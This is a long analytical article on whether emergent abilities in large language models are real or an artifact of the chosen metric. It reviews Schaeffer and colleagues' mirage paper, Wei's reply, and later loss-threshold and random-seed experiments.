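The argument still partly works with the smaller figure of 1,320 curves. If each curve had a 1% chance of a false jump, about 13 would show one, so the critics are right that a few striking curves picked from a large collection don't prove much. But chance could explain all 67 tasks on Wei's list only if about 5% of the curves had false jumps.

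How often that happens depends mostly on the number of test questions. On a test with 32 yes-or-no questions, a model that guesses has about a 1% chance of getting at least 23 right, or 72%. With 1,000 questions, its chance of reaching even 60% is less than one in a billion. BIG-Bench has both short and long tests. One task on which LaMDA showed a jump, a test of logical arguments, has only 32 questions.

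Luck is a much worse explanation for scores on exact-match tasks, because a guess is almost never correct. GPT-3's 80% accuracy on three-digit addition, for example, couldn't have come from luck.

The rarity of declines is another reason to doubt that luck explains most of the list. Random noise should make large models look suddenly worse about as often as suddenly better, but the annotators who labelled 67 tasks as emergent found only five on which models got worse with scale, whether suddenly or gradually. Multiple comparisons are therefore a poor explanation for the list as a whole, though they are still a good reason to distrust individual jumps on small tests.

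### LaMDA under the Brier score

The BIG-Bench analysis is strongest for LaMDA, because BIG-Bench had made that family's outputs available. Schaeffer and colleagues could therefore compare two metrics on the same tasks and models. They picked tasks on which LaMDA's multiple choice grade jumped, and when they plotted the Brier score instead, the jumps disappeared.

This applies the GPT-3 study's approach to the multiple-choice tasks that the earlier study couldn't address. It answers the objection that partial credit for long answers can't explain jumps on tests where the model only picks an option. At least on these tasks, the probabilities were changing while the grade stayed flat.

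But the Brier score, where lower is better, can improve even when a model gets no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a small model answers yes-or-no questions by putting a probability of 0.95 on one option, and is right half the time. Its squared errors add up to 0.005 when it is right and 1.805 when it is wrong, so its average Brier score is about 0.91. A larger model that is no better at picking the right option, but always gives both options 0.5, scores 0.50. The larger model scores better only because it is less confident.

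Something like this may have happened with LaMDA. The researchers who claimed emergence in 2022 had found that larger LaMDA models gave less extreme probabilities on three multiple-choice tasks. If the critics rescored any of these tasks, part of the smooth improvement in the Brier score could come from falling confidence, while the ability to pick the right answer still appeared only in larger models. To separate the two, one would need to plot the correct option's lead over the other options at each model size.

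The comparison also covers few tasks. Wei's list has eight BIG-Bench tasks under LaMDA, and at least four of these require written answers, such as sorting or unscrambling words. The Brier score needs a fixed set of options, so it doesn't apply to those tasks. LaMDA may also have shown jumps on tasks listed under GPT-3, but the result still concerns one model family and doesn't show whether the 42 PaLM cases would disappear in the same way.

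### Making jumps in vision networks

For the last study, Schaeffer and colleagues trained their own networks. They chose image tasks because, as far as they knew, nobody had reported sudden jumps in the abilities of vision models. According to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, vision researchers don't use such harsh metrics, and when Schaeffer applied them to a vision model, the apparent emergence showed up there too.

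The simplest of the three experiments used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Schaeffer and colleagues trained small convolutional networks, a standard design for images, with roughly 10,000 to 100,000 parameters. The share of digits that the networks recognised rose smoothly with size. Then the researchers changed the test so that a network scored a point only if it recognised every digit in a group. With groups of six, eight or ten, the curve looked like the jumps published as emergent abilities, especially when they plotted only a few network sizes.

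The arithmetic is the same as for exact string match. If four networks recognise 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% of digits, they get all ten digits in a group right about 0.1%, 11%, 60% and 90% of the time. The formula p^L only approximates accuracy on the digits of a sum, but here it is exact on average if the images in a group are drawn independently. The researchers could have calculated the new curve from the networks' ordinary accuracy without running the test, so the experiment demonstrates the formula and could hardly have come out differently.

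The second experiment applied the same rule to Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters. This time the networks were transformers, as GPT-3 is, but with around a million parameters. They read a sequence of images and labels and had to classify each character. Accuracy on single characters rose with size, and a jump appeared when a sequence counted as correct only if the network classified every character in it correctly.

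The third experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. Schaeffer and colleagues trained them on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs, and made the networks larger by widening the layer that holds the compressed image. As the networks grew, the average squared error of the reconstructions fell smoothly. The researchers then invented a metric, the share of images whose error is below a cutoff. With some cutoffs, the score stayed near zero for the smaller networks and then rose sharply. This happens when many images have similar errors, so that a slightly better network brings a large share of them under the cutoff.

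In each experiment, the networks improved smoothly and the chosen metric produced the jump. This proves that a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the model. It also shows that the effect isn't limited to language models or to one type of network. But the experiments can't show that metrics produced the jumps in GPT-3 or PaLM, because a different cause could produce a curve of the same shape.

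Schaeffer and colleagues support the connection by placing each curve beside a similar published jump. But resemblance is a loose standard, and one of the published curves comes from a BIG-Bench periodic-table task that the 2022 annotators had classified as improving smoothly.

The metrics also differ in how natural they are. Nobody had a reason to require ten correct digits in a row from an image classifier before Schaeffer and colleagues wanted to produce a jump. Exact match, by contrast, is the obvious way to mark a sum, since an answer with one wrong digit is wrong. This difference doesn't affect the mathematics, but it makes the jump in arithmetic harder to dismiss as the result of a researcher's odd choice of metric.

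The vision experiments also contain some evidence against the critics' account of multiple-choice tests. In their preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that claimed emergent abilities appear most often under multiple choice grade, which scores each answer as simply right or wrong. Vision researchers routinely score image classification the same way, yet the MNIST digit-recognition networks improved smoothly under this rule, and Schaeffer and colleagues labelled that curve as showing no emergent ability. A jump appeared only when they required several correct answers at once.

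## The replies, and how the published claim narrowed

Jason Wei answered the critics on his website in May 2023. He gave four reasons why emergent abilities matter: extrapolating from small models doesn't predict them, developers don't explicitly train for them, nobody knows their full range because nobody has tested every possible task, and further scaling will probably bring more. The critics mainly dispute the first reason, and most of his reply defends it.

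### Exact answers and partial credit

Wei accepts that performance on some tasks jumps under exact match and improves smoothly under another metric. He thinks the jumps still matter, because exact match often measures what people want. Someone who asks ChatGPT for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he sees little point in giving it partial credit and thinks any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. Researchers also work to raise benchmark scores, so he wants the scores to reward the behaviour people care about.

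In February 2024, Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* used almost the same example to explain the critics' side. In that example, 100 plus 278 is 378, and 376 seems a much more accurate answer than −9.34.

Token edit distance doesn't measure this kind of closeness, however. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. An answer of 2724 is only one edit away from correct but off by 7,000. Conversely, if the sum is 10000, an answer of 9999 is off by one but needs five edits, counting each digit as a token. This is another reason to doubt that GPT-3's smaller versions were getting better at addition as steadily as their edit distance improved. It doesn't undermine the critics' explanation of the jump, which only requires that the models get individual tokens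 right more and more often.

The best answer to Wei is that people can want exact answers and still need a more gradual metric to see how far a small model is from giving them. In the version of their paper published at NeurIPS, Schaeffer and colleagues recommend choosing a metric to suit its purpose. They write that continuous or linear metrics are probably better for forecasting, and that anyone who prefers a metric like exact match may need a very large test set. They acknowledge that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and say they know of no study on whether people judge performance by thresholds.

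Some abilities are dangerous only once a model passes a threshold. In an online forum thread about the preprint by Schaeffer and colleagues, one commenter gave the example of designing a pathogen, where an AI that gets 90% of the way might be tolerable but one that completes the design would be deadly. The commenter still welcomed the paper, since developers might find a continuous measure that rises before the ability becomes dangerous.

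### Choosing the metric in advance

Wei agreed that such a surrogate metric would be very significant if it let researchers predict the score they care about. He described how they might use small models to forecast a large model's loss on the correct answers, and then convert that loss into exact-match accuracy. He had seen no substantial evidence that this worked, and the critics had not tried it, so his objection was sound when he made it.

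Converting loss into accuracy is the harder step. If every small model scores zero, a forecaster has no examples of how accuracy rises as the loss falls. The critics' formula p^L could substitute for those examples, but its results depend heavily on the assumption that mistakes are independent. Researchers later tested forecasts of this kind.

Some forum commenters doubted that smooth curves would help much with the abilities they worried about. One wrote that they didn't know at what perplexity (a measure calculated from the loss) a model could rewrite large codebases on its own or do novel biology research. Another accused the critics of choosing their metrics with hindsight. This commenter argued that you can always find a scale that straightens a rising curve after you've seen it, but that this doesn't help unless you can pick the scale beforehand. They found the jumps surprising because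 the people who wrote the BIG-Bench tasks had chosen ordinary metrics like accuracy without thinking about scaling.

A defender of the paper replied that partial credit is a natural idea, and that researchers may have overlooked it only because teachers usually mark answers right or wrong, which is easy, and can't see the probabilities a student gives to each answer. The defender also made a testable prediction that most benchmarks would continue to show gradual progress under token edit distance and the Brier score.

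The charge of hindsight is weaker for the Brier score than for token edit distance. The Brier score dates from 1950 and was already a BIG-Bench metric, while the critics adapted token edit distance from a standard way to compare strings of characters. But they applied both metrics to tasks where they already knew there was a jump, so neither result shows that they could have picked the right metric in advance.

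Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the critics don't explain how to predict which metrics will show abrupt improvement, or when. She concluded that the abilities are "still unpredictable" in that sense. Her criticism is partly unfair, since the critics' formula does predict that exact match will give steeper curves for longer answers. But a developer can't use the formula to predict the model size at which a new task's curve will start to rise unless someone has measured the loss on that task.

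Wei also discussed two objections to how people had drawn the graphs. The first was that the jumps appear only because the graphs show model size on a logarithmic axis. He redrew an arithmetic example on a linear axis, and the score still rose sharply between 7 and 13 billion parameters. He also defended the logarithmic axis, because developers usually make each model several times larger than the last.

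The second objection was that the rise would look smooth if developers trained enough models of intermediate sizes. Wei called this reasonable in theory. He argued that the score would still be flat up to some size and then start to climb, so extrapolating from the flat part would give the wrong forecast. His claim no longer required a literal break in the curve, only a rise that researchers couldn't predict from the scores of smaller models. He said researchers could predict GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, but couldn't predict some other behaviours even from a model with half the compute.

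Wei admitted that his definition had a gap. A model with one or two parameters lacks almost every ability, so almost every ability counts as emergent if the comparison starts there. The linguist Tal Linzen had suggested setting a minimum model size, and Wei agreed that this could help.

### Jumps that a harsh metric may not explain

Wei's most direct evidence against the critics is a BIG-Bench task on transliteration with the International Phonetic Alphabet (IPA), whose symbols stand for speech sounds. The loss on the arithmetic task was slightly smoother than the usual score. Wei pointed out that the loss itself has a large kink on the IPA task, which breaks the trend and is hard to predict.

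The critics' formula can turn a smooth loss into a jump in the score, but it can't explain a kink in the loss itself, so the IPA result is a counterexample to the idea that metrics explain every jump. It is only one task, though, and some other measurement might still have shown earlier progress.

Wei also repeated the 2022 finding that some scores jump at the same threshold even under metrics that give partial credit. This is weak evidence when the metric is BLEU or ROUGE, because both are steep themselves. Schaeffer and colleagues simulated this steepness only for ROUGE in the May preprint and added BLEU in the NeurIPS version.

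Alex Tamkin, a researcher at Anthropic, made a broader version of the objection. He praised the critics for separating the steps of multistep tasks, but told Quanta Magazine that "we can't say that all of these jumps are a mirage." He thought the literature still showed jumps on some single-step tasks and under some continuous metrics. The article doesn't give his examples, but later experiments tested the same point.

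Wei offered two more kinds of evidence. The first is U-shaped scaling, in which performance gets worse over several model sizes and then suddenly improves. He doubted that a different metric or graph would make such a curve look smooth or predictable.

For written answers, the mathematics supports him. If accuracy is p^L, where p is the probability of getting each token right and L is the number of tokens in the answer, then accuracy rises whenever p rises. Exact-match scoring can therefore make steady progress look sudden, but it can't make that progress look like a decline.

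Multiple-choice tests are less clear. Suppose three models of increasing size give the correct option probabilities of 0.35, 0.40 and 0.60, and the strongest wrong option 0.30, 0.50 and 0.35, with the rest split evenly between two other options. The models' grades are 1, 0 and 1, although the probability of the correct option rises each time. The Brier score, where lower is better, goes from 0.57 to 0.62 and then to 0.28, so the middle model does worst on that metric too. Switching to the critics' preferred metric would not remove the U shape here, because the middle model put half its probability on one wrong option.

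Wei's other example is chain-of-thought prompting, which hurts small models and helps large ones. He argues that small models can't produce long chains of reasoning, so their flawed attempts lead to worse answers. One forum commenter agreed that many claims of emergence are overrated, but thought the critics' paper "way overclaims", because chain-of-thought prompting and few-shot learning don't work in smaller models.

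However, a technique can start to help at some model size without any sudden change in the models. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and one mistake makes the answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time will solve about 11% of such problems by writing out the steps, and a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will solve about 60%. If the two models solve 20% and 25% by answering directly, writing out the steps hurts the first and helps the second, even though accuracy on single steps could have improved gradually with size.

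### When the task itself is all or nothing

In that example, the metric doesn't cause the steep rise, because changing it would not make the weaker model's chains of reasoning lead to the right answer more often. Boaz Barak's December 2023 analysis on Windows on Theory relies on this point. He called the critics' paper beautiful but concluded that not all emergent abilities are a mirage.

Barak's reason is that many real tasks, especially those that involve reasoning, require a model to succeed at several steps in a row. He compares this to tossing several coins and needing heads on every one. The critics use the same mathematics, but they apply it to a researcher's decision to require a fully correct string, while Barak applies it to tasks in which one wrong step can cause errors in all the steps after it.

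Barak also describes an experiment that complicates the advice to use continuous metrics. He and his colleagues trained networks to compute parities, that is, to decide whether the number of ones in a hidden subset of the input is odd or even. Both the error rate and the loss dropped abruptly during training, but the networks' weights showed more gradual progress on the relevant parts of the input.

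The loss is a continuous metric, but it gave no more warning than the error rate. Seeing the gradual progress would have required looking inside the network and knowing which weights mattered. The experiment followed small networks through training and did not compare models of different sizes, so it can't show that GPT-3's abilities developed this way. But it shows that a jump in the loss can hide steady progress, and that outsiders who see only a model's outputs may have no way to detect that progress.

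### From the May preprint to the NeurIPS paper

Schaeffer and colleagues posted their first preprint in April 2023. In the abstract quoted in the forum thread about it, apparently from that version, they argued that a researcher can choose one metric that suggests an emergent ability or another that doesn't. In the abstract of the 22 May version, they made the stronger claim that emergent abilities appear because of the researcher's choice of metric. They kept that claim in the final paper's abstract but made other passages more cautious.

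| Subject | Preprint, May 2023 | NeurIPS version, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the metric | "likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities" | "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities" |
| Earlier claims of emergence | "might likely be a mirage" | "some" of them "appear to be mirages" |
| Main diagram's conclusion | The choice of metric creates emergent abilities | The choice of metric can explain why people observe them |
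| Breaks in the scaling law as a rival explanation | Contrasted with the critics' own explanation | "Both explanations could be true" |

The rival explanation in the last row comes from Ethan Caballero and colleagues, who describe scaling with several power laws joined at breaks. If a task's loss follows such a curve, its rate of improvement can change at a break, and the emergent ability is real. In the preprint, Schaeffer and colleagues contrasted this with their own view that researchers induce emergent abilities even when a single power law holds. In the final version, they accepted that some abilities might genuinely appear abruptly. They also became more positive about Michaud and colleagues' theory that networks learn separate skills one by one. In the preprint, they had noted only that emergent abilities might be real under the theory's strong assumptions about data, but in the final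 version they called it a very interesting hypothesis that deserves more study.

The final paper also has a new limitations section. It begins by repeating a statement from the preprint's discussion that nothing in the paper should be read as claiming that large language models can't have emergent abilities. It adds that the researchers could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, and it includes the point about human preferences.

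Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain in the paper why they changed the wording. The main experiments are the same in both versions, and the narrower claim fits them better. Rescoring two arithmetic tasks and some of LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks can show that metrics caused some jumps, but it can't show that they caused all of them.

Some of the strong wording remained in the final paper. The heading of the main diagram still states that the researcher's chosen metrics create emergent abilities, and the theory section still claims that three factors can "fully" explain sharp and unpredictable changes. Readers can therefore cite the paper for either a broad claim or a narrow one.

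In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2023 Paper Awards*, Globerson, Saenko and colleagues (2023) named the mirage paper one of two outstanding main-track papers. They printed the abstract from the May preprint, in which "alleged emergent abilities evaporate" under different metrics or better statistics. In the final abstract, the word "alleged" is gone and "evaporate" has become "disappear".

### How others restated the result

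The boldest public version of the claim appeared in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, a news article that Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) published on 8 May 2023, before the critics had softened their wording. The article quotes Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric." It suggests that the work could end the fear that a larger model might become unpredictable and malevolent. More than 1,000 technology leaders had recently signed an open letter that called for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments and cited "emergent capabilities" as a danger.

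Stanford HAI also reports that 25 of 29 metrics showed continuous, linear growth in ability. The paper counts 39 metrics and finds possible jumps under at most five of them, but it doesn't establish that scores under the others grew linearly. The critics looked for high emergence scores, and a curve with a jump can have a low one. Berti and colleagues point out that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get an emergence score of only 8.5.

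The article then concludes that people don't need to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence. In Schaeffer's words, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." This goes well beyond the evidence. To see it coming, someone would need a metric that rises gradually beforehand, and would need to know what score on it corresponds to general intelligence. The critics had smoothed the curves of a few existing tasks after the jumps were known.

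Nine months later, Koyejo was more cautious in Quanta Magazine, saying that strong claims of emergence have as much to do with how researchers measure as with what the models do. He still said that the transition is much more predictable than people think, although the paper had not made a forecast to show this. The article also quotes Xia Hu, a computer scientist at Rice University, who expected that metrics would not explain away emergence in larger, more complicated models. That is a guess about future systems, so it isn't evidence against the critics' account of the 2022 results.

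The simplest version of the critics' claim still circulates despite the changes to the paper. At a Stanford reading group in March 2026, the slides on the paper by Schaeffer and colleagues included the question "Is this real?" and gave the critics' answer as "no", although the final paper's answer is closer to "not always".

Berti and colleagues lean against the mirage claim in their survey. They object that some of the token edit distance curves are irregular, and that Schaeffer and colleagues gave no error bounds or statistical tests for their claim that their formula matches GPT-3's results. Both criticisms are fair. They also count only three tasks on which the Brier score removed LaMDA's jumps, and note that a Swahili proverb task had shown no jump under the original metric either.

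Berti and colleagues' objection to the larger test sets is less convincing. They point out that on answers of three to five digits, GPT-3's accuracy still climbs from under 10% to nearly 100% between the smaller models and the largest, though the critics' logarithmic vertical axis makes the climb look gentler. They conclude that the emergent abilities had not evaporated. But the critics' explanation predicts a steep climb in accuracy. The critics added the extra test questions to show that small models score above zero, and the results confirmed this. The critics are partly to blame for the confusion, because they wrote in their graph's caption that emergent abilities "evaporate upon using better statistics."

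Berti and colleagues also repeat the claim that performance jumps on several tasks even under continuous metrics, including IPA transliteration and French-to-English translation. But their translation example uses BLEU, which the critics classify as discontinuous. Newer experiments that they review support the claim better. In these, researchers trained their own models and still found jumps under continuous metrics.

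They doubt that benchmark curves can settle the question. They follow Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, who argued in 2025 that an ability is emergent only if the network has reorganised internally so that what it does can be explained more simply than by its individual weights. Neither a sudden jump nor a smooth curve shows whether this has happened. According to Berti and colleagues, researchers have begun to find such mechanisms for a handful of abilities but have not tested most of the 137 on Wei's list.

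## Tests for real thresholds in models researchers could train or inspect

The 2022 claim and the 2023 reanalysis both relied on a handful of finished models per family. Researchers who train their own models, or download checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), can measure performance at many more points, choose any metric, and repeat a run to check the result. Several teams have done this, and some jumps still appeared when they used a continuous metric.

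### A threshold in the training loss

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these experiments. Researchers at the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text. Each model trained on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens, with a checkpoint saved about every 43 billion. Assuming six FLOPs per parameter per token, the largest took about 4.8×10²³ FLOPs to train, in the range where MMLU scores had already jumped in the 2022 data.

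The researchers tested the checkpoints on 12 benchmarks and plotted the scores against pre-training loss, the average cross-entropy loss on the training text. On eight benchmarks, scores improved from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar Chinese exam benchmark), GSM8K (maths word problems) and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. At that loss, the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 11%. The threshold was about the same for all four benchmarks and all three model sizes.

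Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters, on at most 500 billion tokens each. Models with the same loss got nearly the same scores whatever their size. On the four benchmarks with a threshold, all 28 stayed close to chance.

To test the critics' explanation, Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The probability of the correct option began to rise at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score, where lower is better, was already improving before that point. They argue that this early improvement wasn't progress on the task, since the score also improves when a model merely becomes less overconfident. Guessing, with 25% on each of four options, scores 0.75, and the models did no better than that until the loss reached the threshold.

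Du and colleagues then applied the same test to LaMDA, whose jumps had disappeared when the critics switched to the Brier score. One of the critics' published values looked too low, so they inferred that the critics had divided each score by the number of options. With that correction, guessing would score between 0.16 and 0.25 on the four tasks, and only the largest LaMDA beat guessing. If the inference is right, the smooth curves mostly reflected smaller models becoming less overconfident, and the ability to pick the right answer still appeared only in the largest one.

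These results refute the broad claim in the critics' May 2023 preprint that metrics are probably wholly responsible for emergent abilities, but they don't refute the narrower claim in the final paper. Du and colleagues used continuous metrics only on the two multiple-choice exams. On GSM8K, only exactly correct answers get credit, so the scoring rule could still explain why its curve starts out flat.

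Scores also climb gradually, without a leap, once loss falls below 2.2. The experiment therefore supports unpredictability but not sharpness, the two properties that the critics took to define emergence.

Models improved from the start on RACE, a reading test with similar prompts. This suggests that the flat part on MMLU and C-Eval wasn't caused by models first having to learn how to answer multiple-choice questions. Du and colleagues suspect, but didn't test, that the difference is difficulty, since MMLU and C-Eval require outside knowledge while RACE gives the model a passage to read.

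### Why the horizontal axis matters

Du and colleagues propose a new definition to go with their graphs. An ability is emergent if models with a higher pre-training loss lack it and models with a lower one have it. They write the score, measured as the improvement over chance, as:

score = 0 if L ≥ η, and f(L) if L < η

L is the pre-training loss, η (eta) is the threshold, and f is a function that rises as the loss falls. If every model in a family trains on the same number of tokens, the loss depends on the number of parameters N:

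L(N) = L_∞ + (N₀/N)^α

L_∞ is the part of the loss that no increase in size can remove, and N₀ and α are positive constants. Setting L(N) equal to η gives the size at which the ability appears:

N = N₀ (η − L_∞)^(−1/α)

A threshold in loss therefore implies a threshold in size, but not a fixed one, because training a small model on more text lowers its loss and can take it across the threshold. In the 2022 data, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 was no better than chance on MMLU. Du and colleagues' 1.5-billion-parameter model, trained on ten times as many tokens, crossed the threshold.

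A graph of performance against model size shows how large a model has to be to do a task, given how its developer trains it. Plotting performance against loss instead shows how well a model has to predict text before it can do the task, however it got that good. The loss graph is better for finding out whether a threshold exists, because differences in training length no longer blur the curve. But it can make a rise look steeper than it would on the size graph, which is the one someone planning a larger model would use. Under the power law that Kaplan and colleagues fitted in 2020, cutting the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 takes about 3.5 times as many parameters.

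The new definition has the same gap Wei admitted in his own, because an untrained model has a very high loss and no abilities. The evidence for a threshold comes from the long flat stretch in the curves, which isn't part of the one-sentence definition.

The figure of 2.2 also applies only to these models. Pre-training loss depends on the text and on how the developer splits it into tokens, so nobody can predict GPT-3's abilities by comparing its loss with 2.2. Du and colleagues checked two other families, LLaMA and Pythia, and found that scores again tracked the loss. They could not confirm the thresholds in either family, because the largest Pythia model scored at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, and LLaMA's developers had not released its intermediate checkpoints.

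### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

A model's average score on a benchmark can stay flat while its scores on groups of questions change a lot. Wu and Lo (2024) looked for such changes in 56 open models from 19 families, without training any themselves. In *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, they divided MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by difficulty and tracked performance on each group as training compute increased.

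On the hardest questions, performance followed a U-shaped curve, getting worse with scale and then better. On the easiest, it got better, then worse, then steadily better. Among the smaller models the two trends roughly cancelled out, so average performance stayed flat. The average rose sharply from about 3×10²² FLOPs, where performance on the easy questions began to improve again. Wu and Lo found similar patterns, some of them mild, on five BIG-Bench tasks, but not on three tasks where accuracy improves steadily with scale.

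Wu and Lo attribute the U shape to distraction. One MMLU question asks where, according to the second law of thermodynamics, heat doesn't flow. On average, small models gave their lowest probability to the correct answer and one of their highest to the answer that would be right if the question had asked where heat does flow. Slightly better models may make this mistake more often, until models become good enough to take account of the "doesn't". For the easy questions, Wu and Lo point to double descent, a known pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again as networks grow.

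The weak point is how they measured difficulty. They ranked questions by how well the models below the threshold had answered them, then plotted the performance of those same models. This can produce mirror-image curves even if the models have no ability to answer the questions. Suppose that small models develop a shared bias toward certain options, giving a favourite 70% and the other three 10% each. If the favourite is right on a quarter of the questions, those questions will look easy and the rest hard, while the average probability of the correct answer stays at 25%. As the bias gets stronger, performance improves on the "easy" group and declines on the "hard" one. When larger models lose the bias, both trends reverse.

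Some of Wu and Lo's examples fit this reading. The easiest group includes a question about what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, which few people would call easy. For a question about what people make from cacao seeds, the probability of "chocolate" was 37% in a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, 71% at 160 million and 32% at 1 billion. The drop between the last two is unlikely to reflect a real loss of knowledge. Wu and Lo also report that the U shape on hard questions largely disappears when they measure accuracy instead, because accuracy falls to almost zero and stays there.

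*From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that pooling easy and hard questions can create an apparent threshold. Here the pooling, not the metric, would hide the changes in the smaller models. Wu and Lo's main result therefore explains why the average is flat but doesn't test whether the metric caused the jump.

Their comparison of metrics is more relevant to the mirage account. They scored three tasks by accuracy and by two continuous metrics, both based on the squared difference between 1 and the probability of the correct answer. One rescales the probabilities to cover only the listed options, and the other uses the model's original probabilities.

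| Task | Accuracy | Rescaled to the listed options | Original probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | sharp rise | sharp rise | sharp rise |
| BIG-Bench arithmetic | sharp rise | sharp rise | gradual |
| Persian questions | sharp rise | gradual | gradual |

The critics are right about the Persian questions, but the MMLU result agrees with what Du and colleagues found in models they trained themselves. For arithmetic, the answer depends on the choice of continuous metric. The original probabilities give a more gradual curve but track accuracy less closely on arithmetic and the Persian questions. A model can raise the probability of the correct answer just by learning that the listed options are likely to come next.

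Wu and Lo chose the threshold for each task by eye. Their models differ in training data and design as well as scale, so some bends in the curves may reflect differences between model families.

### Two clusters of training runs

Most scaling graphs show one training run per model size. Repeating a run with a different random seed, which sets the network's starting values and the order of its training data, can change the result. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) measured this variation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* by training hundreds of small transformers that differed only in size and seed.

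In their main experiment, the networks learned to add numbers of up to 35 digits and then had to add 40-digit numbers. The researchers made the task easier by letting the networks write the answer backwards and giving them markers to keep track of digit positions. They trained 200 networks at each size. At many sizes, the scores fell into two clusters, one high and one low, with few in between.

A simple example shows how such clusters can make one run jump while the average rises gradually. Suppose that a successful network scores 90%, a failed one scores 5%, and success becomes more likely with size:

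| Size | Chance of success | Average over many runs | Most common score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 22% | 5% |
| 2 | 40% | 39% | 5% |
| 3 | 60% | 56% | 90% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 90% |

The average rises by 17 points at every step. But someone who trains only one network per size has about a 54% chance of seeing a single jump from 5% to 90%, which could come at any of the three steps. There's also a 39% chance that a larger network will do worse than a smaller one somewhere along the curve. Zhao and colleagues note that some BIG-Bench curves go up and down in this way.

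In the real addition results, too, the most common score jumped at a certain network size, while the average and the share of networks scoring above 20% mostly rose more gradually. Depending on the seeds, the same task, data and metric could produce a curve that looked emergent or a nearly straight line.

Exact match can exaggerate differences between networks, so Zhao and colleagues also used a continuous error score. For each test sum, they took the loss on the token the network predicted worst, then averaged these losses over all the sums. The error scores formed two clusters at the sizes where accuracy had. They should have formed only one if the networks were much alike and exact match had split them at a cutoff. The two clusters probably formed because some networks had learned a method of addition that works on longer numbers and others had not.

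The critics could object to scoring networks by their worst token. Under token edit distance, which they prefer, a network that gets one digit wrong would score almost as well as a perfect one, so the clusters might lie closer together. Zhao and colleagues chose the worst token because mistakes are rare and an average over all the tokens would hide them. In a second task, which involved counting, the failed networks were more spread out under the continuous score and the two clusters were less distinct.

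One change in the addition experiment was abrupt even across many seeds. Highly successful networks appeared once networks had three layers, or two attention heads (parallel units that relate tokens to one another) per layer. In the counting task, all one-layer networks did almost perfectly at the lengths they had trained on, but none could handle longer sequences, however wide it was. This suggests a real minimum size for learning the skill. But most networks just above the minimum still failed, so a single series of runs would probably put the threshold too high.

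The experiment limits the mirage account, because a jump between two runs can be a real difference in what the networks have learned. It also undercuts the idea that an ability switches on at one size, since the same skill can appear at a smaller size with one seed than with another.

It also offers a different explanation for U-shaped curves, which Wei had cited as something metrics couldn't produce. In the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose as networks got wider. Accuracy among the successful networks (those above 50%) rose throughout, and only the chance of success dipped. This U shape arose without the distraction that Wu and Lo describe, but it doesn't show that either explanation holds for large models.

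### How far the seed results reach

Because training hundreds of large language models from scratch would cost far too much, Zhao and colleagues took two trained models, the 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5, and reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained the models further on mixes of news text and MMLU questions. They used 80 random starts per mix, though their appendix mentions only 20 for the mixes with the larger model.

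When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most of the 0.5-billion-parameter models scored close to zero. At 10%, one cluster stayed near zero and another scored at least 25%, which is chance on MMLU. Above 20%, every model scored around or above chance. The larger model already did so at 10%. The loss on MMLU answers also formed clusters at the 10% mix, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The loss on ordinary training text did not form clusters.

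This is much weaker evidence about emergence than the addition experiment. The models near zero weren't giving valid multiple-choice answers, and many of those in the other cluster scored little better than chance. The main difference between the clusters was therefore whether a model had relearned the answer format. Zhao and colleagues reproduced a jump from zero to roughly chance, but the disputed jump on MMLU starts at chance.

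The researchers also gave the 0.5-billion-parameter model two passes through the data and the 1.5-billion-parameter model five, so some of the larger model's greater consistency may come from the extra training. All the runs for one size shared the same pre-trained lower layers, so they varied less than independent runs would.

In a third experiment, researchers trained small language models from scratch to turn statements into questions. The correct rule moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, so the question for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" begins with "Does". A network that moves the first auxiliary verb instead will begin with "Doesn't". The training questions fitted both rules. With one mix of training sentences, three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy on sentences where the two rules give different questions. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored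 zero. Larger networks gave more extreme results here, so variation between random seeds may not always disappear as models grow.

### Abrupt changes during training

Some researchers look for thresholds within a single training run. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) studied language models that fill in missing words and found that performance on phrases jumped at certain moments, even where the average loss on held-out text fell smoothly. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) reports that averaging all the data into one loss curve hides most such changes. Its method splits the loss into parts and groups examples that improve at the same time, which reveals separate moments when the model learns particular concepts.

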